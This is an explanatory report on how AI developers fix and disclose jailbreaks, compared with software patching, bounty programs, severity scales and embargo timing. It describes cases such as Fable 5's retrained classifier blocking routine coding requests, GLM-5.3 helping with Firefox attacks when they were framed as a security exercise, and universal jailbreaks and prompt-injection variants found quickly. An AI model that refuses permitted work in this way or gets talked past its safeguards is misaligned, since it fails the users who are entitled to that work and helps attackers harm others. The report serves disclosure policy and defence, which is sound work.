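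Google's analysts think attackers may get more from AI by aiming it at patched flaws than at unknown ones, because a patch leaves a limited amount of code to examine. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, also describes two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software. Researchers used language models to build working exploits for them within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, attackers who had probably also used language models began a campaign that hit hundreds of organizations. But other attackers had been using the flaws before disclosure, so the patch was not the only way to learn of them.

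Many attempts to build an exploit from a patch fail. After the maintainers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work. Attackers also still use unknown flaws, called zero-days. Google counted 22 in use in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

Vendors can respond by shortening the patch gap. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough and advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. Brumley and colleagues proposed encrypted patches in 2008 for the same purpose, to stop attackers from studying a fix before users can install it.

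### Hosted models

Patch diffing is dangerous for ordinary software because an attacker who learns the flaw from the patch can use it on every machine still running the old version. When a company hosts its own AI model, almost no old versions stay in use after a fix, so someone who works out which jailbreak was fixed has learned a technique that no longer works there. The danger for a hosted model is therefore much smaller than the comparison with software suggests.

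Attackers still have a period before the fix when they know of a technique and the developer is working on a response. The developer may also have several models to protect, and an older one that is still available may stay vulnerable for longer.

Outsiders can see what a hosted model now refuses, but they can learn much less about a flaw from a refusal than from a corrected line of code. Developers change their models for many reasons, and the same request may get different answers on different attempts. A fix can also affect far more than the jailbreak. Fable 5's retrained classifier blocked routine coding requests, so a newly blocked request was weak evidence of what the reported technique had been.

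Published descriptions may be more useful to attackers. But the programmer in Schneier's example presumably had the program's source code, which AI agents could search in private. Someone with a vague description of a jailbreak has to test guesses on the company's servers, where monitoring may detect them. A vague description is therefore probably less useful for finding a jailbreak than for finding a flaw in open software, unless the same technique also works on a model that the attacker can run privately.

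It is less clear whether attackers learn from jailbreak fixes in practice. In none of the cases described earlier did an attacker work out a jailbreak from its fix. ZombieAgent comes closest, but its discoverers already knew the details of ShadowLeak. The lack of such cases is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because a developer can see an attacker's prompts but usually not where the idea came from.

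The one relevant measurement concerns prompt injection. Knowing the details of MELON, one of the 12 published defenses described earlier, raised an automated attack's success rate by 19 percentage points. An outsider who only observes a fix learns much less, so the benefit would probably be smaller. But MELON is only one defense, and a weak one. Information might help attackers more against a system they can seldom break by trial and error.

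The remaining worry is that a fix might lead attackers to a variant that still works. That depends on whether the fix left similar weaknesses open, which is also common with software patches.

### Models with released weights

A developer can publish a safer version of an open-weight model, but nobody can recall the old one, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out. The patch gap may therefore never close, and people can compare the two versions indefinitely.

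Attackers have little reason to bother with patch diffing here, even though this sounds like ideal material for it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users of open weights can remove a model's safety controls. An attacker who can do that doesn't need a jailbreak, let alone one reconstructed from a fix. Even removing the controls may be unnecessary. When Ament and colleagues presented their Firefox attacks to GLM-5.3 as a security exercise, neither the model nor the companies hosting it refused.

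The developer's most important decision therefore comes before the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The delay gave defenders more time, but the Firefox attacks came after the weights were published.

Open-weight models also limit how long a fix to a hosted model matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, fixing a jailbreak in a new hosted model still gives defenders those months, but an attacker who can't jailbreak it may be able to get similar help from an open-weight model within about half a year.

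### Weaknesses that several developers share

A company can quickly update its own hosted model, but not other companies' models. If the same technique works on several developers' models, a patch gap exists at each developer that hasn't fixed it.

Developers train their models in similar ways, so different models probably share some flaws. The 11 jailbreaks that 0DIN knew before Fable 5 came out suggest that techniques can carry over to a new model. But they don't carry over to every model, since FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for only two of the four it tested.

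An invented example shows how this resembles the patch gap in software. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak to three developers on the same day. The first fixes it after 2 days, the second after 10 and the third after 40. If the first developer publishes the technique as soon as its own fix is ready, readers can use it against the second developer's model for 8 days and against the third's for 38. If everyone waits until day 40 to publish, the technique will no longer work on any of the three models. In either case, an attacker who had already found the technique could use it against the third model for all 40 days, unless earlier publication made that developer fix it sooner.

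## Whether a software patch closes one flaw or a class of flaws

A patch can remove the reported flaw and leave a similar one elsewhere in the program. Attackers who understood the first flaw can then find and exploit the second more easily. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, counted how often attackers exploit these remaining flaws.

### How often attackers return with a variant

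Of the 24 zero-days that researchers caught attackers using in 2020, six were closely related to flaws that were already public, according to *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021). In some cases, changing a line or two of an old exploit was enough to make a new one. Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants among the 18 zero-days found by mid-June 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives 17 out of 41 for the full year. Eight of the 17 were variants of zero-days that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. The 2022 count seems to be the newest, as Google's review of 2025 doesn't include one.

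The rise from 25% to 41% could easily be chance because the numbers are small. Google also points out that defenders may have become better at recognizing variants. So it is unclear whether patches got worse, but flaws left over from earlier patches clearly made up a large share of the zero-days that attackers used.

Stone calls a patch correct if it stops all exploitation of the reported flaw, and comprehensive if it also fixes the flaw everywhere else it occurs. Vendors often block only the route the reported exploit took. In terms of the four distances described earlier, this is like stopping one jailbreak prompt and some rewordings of it, but not the variants.

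Incomplete patches helped one group attack Internet Explorer repeatedly. Between late 2018 and January 2020, the group exploited four similar flaws in an old part of the browser, using the same method each time. One of Microsoft's patches failed completely, and the original demonstration of the flaw still worked after people installed the patch. The patch for the fourth flaw left another variant, which Microsoft fixed in April 2020.

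Later changes to software can also undo a good patch. The developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it by 2022. AI developers rerun old jailbreaks on new models to catch this kind of mistake.

Google's 41% is a share of the flaws that attackers used, and most patches never lead to an attack, so the failure rate for all patches could be very different. Other researchers started from the patches and found a much lower rate. They collected fixes for 3,094 flaws in 682 open-source projects, from 2005 to 2016. For 440 of the flaws, developers had made further changes more than a day after the first one. The researchers examined 50 of these cases and found that 26 of the original fixes were incomplete and 17 had introduced new errors. If the rest of the 440 were similar, about 7% of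 the 3,094 flaws had an incomplete fix and 5% had a fix that introduced new errors. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers could only find later changes that mentioned the original fix or the flaw's number. Developers typically took half a year to complete an incomplete fix.

The two results are compatible. Google's definition of a variant is broader, since it includes the same mistake in another part of a program. Attackers also have good reason to prefer flaws that a patch left open, because they have already done much of the work, so even if only a small share of patches are incomplete, those patches can lead to a large share of the attacks. For jailbreaks, this suggests that the share of fixes that leave a variant open may be a poor measure of how often skilled attackers use one.

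### SharePoint and React

In July 2025, attackers got around a patch for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft's regular security update that month had dealt with two flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. On July 19, Microsoft warned that attackers were exploiting a variant of one of these flaws, for which it had no patch yet, according to a copy of the warning in GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025). Microsoft released new updates over the next two days. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) now says that the July update had only "partially addressed" the flaws under attack.

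Attackers began using the variant before Microsoft had a complete fix. Defenders may have found at least one of the new flaws independently, since The Hacker News (2025) reports that Microsoft credited the security company Viettel and an anonymous researcher.

It is less clear whether the July patch helped attackers find the flaws. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) dates the first apparent attempts to exploit the original flaws to July 7, a day before the patch was released. Some attackers therefore probably already knew about the original flaws and switched to a variant after the incomplete patch. They may still have studied the patch to find out what it had missed. Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers, and a third China-based group that was using the flaws to install ransomware by July 18.

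In December 2025, defenders found new flaws before attackers did. The developers of React, a widely used library for building websites, had just patched a critical flaw that let attackers run their own code on a server. React (2025) reports that researchers trying to get around this patch found two more flaws in the same software. One could make a server hang, and the other could reveal some of a website's source code. The researchers reported both privately on December 3 and 4, and React released patches on December 11.

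Those patches were incomplete too. React's team found a case they didn't cover and fixed it the same day. By late January, outside researchers had found more ways to crash a server, and users had to update again.

The React team says that critical flaws commonly lead to the discovery of others, because researchers examine the neighboring code and test whether they can get around the fix. It calls the extra disclosures "generally a sign of a healthy response cycle". The team had an interest in reassuring users, having just asked them to update repeatedly, but the record supports its claim fairly well. Defenders found all the later flaws that the team lists, and unlike the original, none of them let an attacker run code. The first patch continued to block the original attack.

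The React case is evidence that a fix can draw people to nearby weaknesses, since the researchers found the next flaws while attacking the patch. They reported those flaws, but two cases can't show how often attackers find such flaws before researchers do. Both cases also became well known because the original flaws were serious.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

Even incomplete patches could improve security if people are running out of flaws to find. Rescorla saw at best weak signs of this in 2004. In 2006, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found stronger evidence in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. About 62% of the flaws reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions had been there since the start of the study, and people reported these old flaws less and less often.

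The decline was slow, however. Half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to be discovered. People may also have reported fewer flaws because they were not searching as hard, which would produce the same decline in the data.

OpenBSD was a favorable case because about 61% of the code in the last version studied had not changed since the study began. Each flaw that developers removed from that code left one fewer to find. AI developers replace their models too often to have an equivalent of this old code.

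Researchers can also estimate how many flaws remain by checking how often different people find the same ones. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and two teams each find 100. On average, the teams will have one flaw in common, a rediscovery rate of 1%. If the program had only 500 flaws, the rate would be 20%.

In 2017, RAND's report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* and a paper by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris gave widely different estimates.

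| | RAND | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | about 200 that a private group had found or bought and kept secret | more than 4,300 that people had reported in browsers and other widely used software |
| What counts as rediscovery | somebody else finds the flaw and makes it public | a second person independently reports the same flaw |
| Rate | 5.7% a year | 15% to 20% within a year |

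RAND's method misses any flaw that a second group found and also kept secret, so its figure is probably lower than the rate at which attackers find the same flaws. The two rates also cover different kinds of flaws. A group that wants its exploits to keep working has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to find, while many people who report flaws for a reward search the same popular products with similar tools. Both rates could therefore be about right for the flaws they cover.

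Even at the lower rate of 5.7% a year, outsiders would find and publish about a quarter of a secret collection within five years if the rate stayed constant (1 − 0.943⁵).

A high rediscovery rate makes a fix more valuable for jailbreaks too, as Rescorla's argument implies. But a technique that takes an expert weeks to find may unlock much more than an easy one, so a developer can't use the rediscovery rate alone to decide which jailbreaks to fix.

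In 2023, Google thought that different people were finding the same software flaws more often, though it could not measure the rate. It had seen more cases of several people receiving credit for the same flaw, and of different attackers exploiting the same zero-day. This may be partly because people read the same published research and get similar ideas. Google considers this overlap good for defenders, because it makes each fix more likely to disable an exploit that an attacker is already using.

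AI is likely to change these rates. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) expected AI to help both attackers and defenders search for flaws faster during 2026. In the example with 10,000 flaws, if AI let each team find 3,000 instead of 100, the rediscovery rate would rise from 1% to 30%. Teams that use the same few AI models may also overlap more in the flaws they find than teams of people with different habits.

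AI may also increase the number of findable flaws by finding ones that no person would have noticed. If there were 100,000 findable flaws and each team found 3,000, the rediscovery rate would be only 3%. It would fall below the original 1% only if the number of findable flaws grew faster than the number each team finds. A higher rate seems somewhat more likely for well-studied programs, which would strengthen the case for fixing the flaws defenders find. Either way, the 2017 estimates are a poor guide to rediscovery rates in 2026.

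### Removing a whole class of flaws

Xiao and colleagues argue that reducing the number of flaws would be a more durable solution than patching them faster. Many of the most serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Memory errors accounted for about 35% of the zero-days Google tracked in 2025.

In older programming languages such as C, programmers have to avoid these errors themselves. A memory-safe language such as Rust has strict rules about how a program may use memory, and the compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects code that breaks them. Programmers can switch off some of these checks in sections they mark as unsafe, but rewriting a component in Rust can still remove nearly all of its memory errors, including undiscovered ones. Rust does not prevent other mistakes, such as forgetting to check a user's permissions,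 and rewriting a large program takes years.

A vendor can also leave the errors in place and make them harder to exploit. Google did this in Chrome with MiraclePtr, a feature aimed at errors in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. These errors made up half of Chrome's known exploitable flaws when Google announced the feature in 2022. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024), in *We're All in this Together*, found that none of the eight Chrome zero-days exploited in 2023 was of this kind, for the first time since Google began keeping track. If half of exploited flaws were normally of this kind, the chance of none in eight would be about 0.4%, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

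But the number of Chrome zero-days that attackers used hardly changed, going from nine in 2022 to eight in 2023. Across Chrome and Safari, attackers shifted toward flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript and in third-party components. Closing a class of flaws thus also led attackers to exploit other kinds, at least in the short term.

The effort still helped, because attackers had to learn about new parts of the browser. Similarly, in 2019, more than half of the Windows zero-days that attackers used were in a single component, Win32k. After Microsoft restricted access to it, attackers had to study many more components. The number of zero-days can even rise as security improves, because attackers may need more flaws to achieve the same result. Several attacks on phones in 2025 combined three or more flaws.

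Over a longer period, browsers seem to have become less attractive targets. They accounted for 19 of the 97 zero-days Google counted in 2023 (about 20%), but less than 10% of the 90 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that the new defenses work, though they think attackers have also become better at hiding. Meanwhile, the share of zero-days in products made for organizations rose from about 12% in 2019 to 48% in 2025. Browser users may be safer, but since the annual total has been fairly stable, attackers as a group seem to have found other products to exploit.

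### What a class-wide fix for a model would be

Memory safety works because it has an exact definition, so a compiler can check every line of a program against it before the program runs. Developers have no comparable definition of a harmful answer, and a neural network has no line of code that causes a jailbreak. They can make a whole class of jailbreaks less likely to work, but they can't prove that every jailbreak in that class will fail.

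The nearest equivalent to a patch that closes a class of flaws may be a safeguard that looks for harmful requests or answers, however an attacker disguises them. Anthropic, for example, trains Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. Such a safeguard is more like MiraclePtr than Rust, because an attacker can still talk the model into helping but gets less from it.

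Developers could instead train a model that lacks the dangerous ability, so that even a successful jailbreak could not unlock it. That would be closer to removing the errors altogether, but in cybersecurity it would also deprive defenders of an ability they need.

The same problem limits classifiers. Google could try to block every memory error in Chrome without taking away anything useful, because no honest user needs a program to misuse its memory. An AI developer, however, has to leave part of a class of jailbreaks open or accept that its classifier will block more harmless requests.

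AI developers can still use some of software companies' methods for checking a patch. Stone recommends finding the root cause, searching for similar flaws, and showing the planned patch to the person who reported the problem, who can look for ways around it. The root cause is hard to find in a model, but a developer can test a fix on many variants of the jailbreak and ask the original reporter to attack it before release.

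Anthropic agrees that jailbreaks are the harder problem, writing in a footnote to its announcement of Fable 5's return that software flaws are generally "more straightforwardly discovered and patched than LLM jailbreaks". The company was explaining why nobody should expect a model to resist every jailbreak, so the comparison suited its argument. The claim about patching is still convincing, because software vendors often leave variants of a flaw unfixed even though they can read the faulty code, and AI developers don't have that advantage.

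The claim about discovery is more doubtful. AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks within hours, whereas many software flaws have stayed hidden for years. Finding one jailbreak may be easier than finding one serious flaw in a well-studied program, but finding all the jailbreaks that a fix should cover may be harder.

When a fix turns out to be incomplete, companies that host their own models have the advantage that their users get every correction automatically. React's users had to install another update each time its developers found something they had missed, and some probably didn't.

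## How jailbreaks are disclosed and what the evidence recommends

A researcher who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when. Security researchers have argued about this for decades and now follow fairly settled customs, but people who find jailbreaks have much less guidance.

### The argument over software flaws

Advocates of secrecy think that whoever finds a flaw should tell only the vendor, if anyone, and that the vendor should fix the flaw without describing it. Their best argument is Rescorla's, which is that publicizing a flaw helps attackers more than users if few attackers would have found it on their own.

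Advocates of full disclosure want whoever finds a flaw to publish all the details immediately. A vendor can easily ignore a private report, because it loses nothing from a flaw its customers don't know about. Publication puts pressure on the vendor, lets users protect themselves by switching off the faulty feature until the patch arrives, and lets other researchers learn from the flaw.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces the practice back about 30 years. US civilian agencies must now have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to adopt coordinated disclosure. The best argument for coordinated disclosure is that a deadline gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a reason to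 do so. Without a deadline, the vendor can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

Security groups set different deadlines for publishing software flaws. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to vendors, has traditionally published 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021, if the vendor meets the deadline, Project Zero has waited 30 days after the patch to publish technical details, so that users have time to install it. In July 2025, it also began announcing which product had a flaw about a week after reporting it, to warn companies that build the product into their own. It leaves technical details out of these announcements because they could also help attackers find the flaw.

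AI has also made the number of vulnerability reports a problem. Under its disclosure policy for flaws its models find in other people's software, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending them large numbers of reports. It may extend its deadline if a patch is unusually hard to deploy, and it moves faster on flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

The argument that full disclosure lets people protect themselves mostly fails for jailbreaks. A company that learns of a flaw in its server can disconnect the server, but a possible victim of a jailbroken model is usually someone who doesn't control the model and can do little with the warning. The argument that disclosure puts pressure on the vendor still applies.

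### What AI developers accept

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two developers with formal programs for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, so they know the process well but are parties to the dispute.

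| Program | Who can report | Reward for a universal jailbreak | May the finder publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | accepted applicants | $50,000 | only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | accepted applicants | up to $25,000 (2025) | only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Fable 5) | anyone | none | yes, after agreeing on the timing |
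| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | jailbreaks excluded | none | no agreed terms |

Rewards for reporting jailbreaks have risen quickly. In 2024, Anthropic announced an invitation-only program that paid up to $15,000 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned a temporary contest into a permanent private program (OpenAI, 2026). For comparison, FAR.AI thought an automated search for a jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost more than $14,000.

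Both weapons programs require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". This protects the public by stopping researchers from posting a working jailbreak before it is fixed, but it also stops them from revealing that a developer took months to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the terms don't clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organization what is wrong with it.

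Anthropic's cybersecurity channel has none of these restrictions. Anthropic opened it after the suspension of Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to that outside pressure. Another reason could be that security researchers already expect to publish their work, whereas few people need to read the details of a biological weapons jailbreak. That would justify keeping the prompts secret, but hardly justifies withholding how long a fix took.

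Anthropic's ordinary bounty for software flaws excludes jailbreaks too. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead, and under that policy it promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other organizations.

Google told researchers that disclosure programs are unsuitable for jailbreaks because a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The experiments give each side some support. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier blocked most variants after one example of each strategy, so a single report can be very useful. But adaptive attackers usually defeated defenses trained on known attacks, which suggests that a lasting fix takes longer. That would be a good reason to set a long deadline, but a poor one for refusing the report.

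Google instead points users to the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked, and the form included a warning that Google might take no action.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, takes reports about its models by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed it a report of a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of this silence, since a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. An understaffed safety team would behave in much the same way, so we can't tell from the silence alone which explanation is right.

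### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Developers also decide for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is, often by rules they don't publish. Severity matters for disclosure because a short deadline makes more sense for a dangerous jailbreak than for a trivial one. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It adds up scores on four axes.

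| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets, tasks or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Someone who knows the technique needs less work and less skill with AI models to mount an attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

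The total gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been serious then, on Anthropic's assumption that no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak with the same output is rated CJS-0.

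This is reasonable, but it makes the rating depend on which example the tester chooses. A researcher who safely demonstrates a jailbreak on an old flaw could get a CJS-0 rating for a technique that would also work on an unknown flaw. The same problem arose with the Amazon report on Fable 5. A fair rating would require testing the technique on harder targets.

The discoverability axis has a different problem, because it can score confidential jailbreaks too low. A public technique gets the full score and a confidential one can get zero, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity even though the technique is unchanged. That is sensible in a measure of present danger, but other people can still find a technique that its reporter keeps confidential. AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks within hours, and zero would be too low a score for a technique that can be found that quickly.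 It would be more accurate to score how long a skilled tester takes to find the jailbreak independently, and to record separately whether it is public.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a broader rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. A common scale would help most if someone other than the developer applied it, because a developer that has advertised its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor.

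### Proposals for a better system

Most disclosure proposals borrow from software security, but Cattell and colleagues explain why its practices are hard to apply to AI models. Models make mistakes all the time, so one bad answer may mean very little. Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter, where a report of one missed email is nearly useless but a report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable. There is also no clear line between a working model and a broken one, and users often can't tell which version they are using. Once the developer changes the model, outsiders can't reproduce the problem. Cattell and colleagues therefore proposed an independent panel to settle disputes between developers and the people who report problems, and an automated system to check reports.

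*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard report forms, broad disclosure programs and a way to send reports to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel describe the details in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Each report would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and estimate how often it produces bad output. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, since a developer's terms of service can forbid the testing that finds jailbreaks. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to the affected companies and agencies, set a delay before publication and consider requests to extend it.

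British officials supported public disclosure programs, but more cautiously. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarizes a 2025 post by Kate S of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Robert Kirk of AISI. They thought such programs could help keep safeguards effective and build a habit of responsible disclosure. But sorting reports takes a lot of work, so they advised developers to fix known weaknesses before inviting more reports and to clearly define what counts as success. They left open how public the programs should be and how developers should handle attacks that work on several models.

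Part of the proposed infrastructure now exists. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to cooperate. CERT/CC has some experience with such flaws. In 2019 it issued a notice about a way to bypass an AI malware detector made by Cylance, although the flaw never got a CVE number.

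Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would check who is submitting reports, grade each jailbreak by a common standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a reward jointly funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks, how serious they are, and how long each developer takes to fix them. Until it exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to limit their NDAs to harmful outputs and full prompts, and to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed.

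A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, so it would be an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce this risk by deleting prompts once every affected developer had confirmed a fix, but researchers could then no longer use them in tests. The proposal's main advantage is that someone with no stake in the result would hold the dates and grades.

### What to publish

A finder can publish the full prompt, a description of the class of technique, or only statistics.

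Publishing the full prompt lets outsiders check a claim. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator made the disputed June 2026 claim about Fable 5 and supported it with screenshots. The screenshots were not enough to settle the matter. Other developers could also use a published prompt to test their own models.

The case against publishing a working prompt is that almost anyone can copy it. In a 2025 assessment of its safeguards, Anthropic said its most important threat was the use of publicly available universal jailbreaks to get persistent guidance. Studies of software flaws have also found that attacks often spread after disclosure. Reviewers and developers can get most of the benefits of publication from a private copy, which is also enough to generate training examples, as Peng and colleagues did.

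Describing the class of jailbreak is usually safer than publishing a working prompt, because an attacker still has to write one. For some techniques, however, the description is enough to carry out the attack. Anyone who reads that a model answers harmful questions about the past can start asking them. Because the safe level of detail varies by jailbreak, a developer could test each draft description on skilled testers who have never seen the jailbreak, comparing how long they take to find a working prompt with the time taken by similar testers who don't have the description. If the description saves them hours, it is too detailed to publish before the fix.

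Attackers gain the least from published statistics. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes how often jailbreak attempts succeed against dozens of models but keeps the test prompts private, partly to keep them out of training data. In its test of chemical weapons safeguards, single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have about a 25% chance of breaking Astra at least once and about a 69% chance of breaking Neon. An attacker could use these figures to choose a target, as with the prices on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but could learn much the same by trying several models. Customers and governments can't find out as easily. However, the public has to trust the tester, because nobody else can rerun a private test.

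The evidence supports publishing statistics routinely, publishing classes of jailbreak after a check, and sharing full prompts only with people who need them to fix or verify something. But all the measurements of how publication affects attacks come from software. Developers could measure this much better for jailbreaks. Arora and colleagues had to set up decoy computers, whereas a company that hosts its own model can search its logs for a technique before and after its publication. Comparing the effects of publishing full prompts and general descriptions would show how much detail matters. No developer seems to have published such a comparison.

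### When to publish

A jailbreak that affects only one hosted model needs no equivalent of Project Zero's extra 30 days, because there is almost no patch gap. If a jailbreak affects several developers' models, publication should wait until the slowest developer has had a reasonable time to respond.

The better reason to delay publication is that the fix may be incomplete, as OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak was. A description published the day after a narrow fix could help attackers find a variant that still works. The developer should therefore use the embargo to test variants, and the embargo should be long enough to allow this.

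Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that an embargo with no end date may lead frustrated researchers to publish in anger or sell a jailbreak to criminals. Such an embargo also removes the pressure on a slow developer to fix the flaw. Anthropic works to disclosure deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software, but researchers in its weapons bounty program may not discuss even a fixed jailbreak in its own models without permission.

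The best length for an embargo depends partly on how soon an attacker would find the same jailbreak. Suppose attackers independently find 6% of such weaknesses a year, close to RAND's estimate for secret software flaws. During a 90-day embargo, they would then have about a 1.5% chance of finding a given one. Publishing on the last day would do far more harm than waiting longer, unless the developer had fixed the jailbreak by then. If attackers instead found half of the weaknesses every month, the chance would be about 88%. Secrecy would then protect almost nobody, and a short deadline would be more useful because it would hurry the developer.

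Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, although bounty programs must have some of the data. Anthropic's program for software flaws pays only the first person to report each flaw, so its staff already have to identify duplicates. Counting duplicate jailbreak reports, with their dates, would allow a first estimate. The estimate would cover only bounty hunters, and attackers may search in other ways, but it would still be better than borrowing a software figure from 2017.

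Disclosure is hardest when nobody can fix the jailbreak. In July 2026, Pliny withheld a claimed universal jailbreak, described as nearly impossible to patch. This was more cautious than posting screenshots, as Pliny had done with Fable 5 a month earlier. If the claim is true, publishing after 90 days would give everybody a technique that developers could not soon stop. But keeping the technique secret prevents others from checking whether the claim is false or exaggerated. An independent body could test the jailbreak privately and announce only whether it works, on which models and how severe it is. Developers and governments could then decide whether to restrict the affected models.

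The finder or developer can eventually publish withheld details. As the Log4Shell example shows, a jailbreak becomes less dangerous as other tools gain the capabilities it unlocks. Once open-weight models have those capabilities, which in cybersecurity has recently taken four to seven months, publishing an old jailbreak of a retired model may give attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Publishing is still risky if the technique also works on the newest models, so the finder or developer should test it on those first.

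### Whom to tell first

The simplest rule is to tell only the developer whose model failed. No other company can fix that model, and each additional person who knows about the jailbreak might leak it. If each company had a 2% chance of leaking it (an invented figure), telling one company would carry a 2% risk, while telling six would carry about 11%.

A jailbreak that works on several developers' models keeps working on each model until its developer fixes the problem, as in the earlier example of three developers. Telling those developers together therefore seems worth the extra risk of a leak when tests show that the jailbreak works on their models. Sending every report to every developer is harder to justify, because jailbreaks don't carry over to every model.

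Researchers currently have to contact each company separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks them to do this when a flaw affects several AI services, but this helps little if the other companies don't accept reports or an NDA forbids researchers from sending them.

Developers can also tell each other about jailbreaks. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June 2026 that the group had set up a system for sharing information. Meserole (2026) lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI is not on the list, and its Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break on FAR.AI's leaderboard. A warning shared only among members might therefore not reach the company that most needs it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members share, which would help outsiders judge whether a separate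 clearinghouse is needed.

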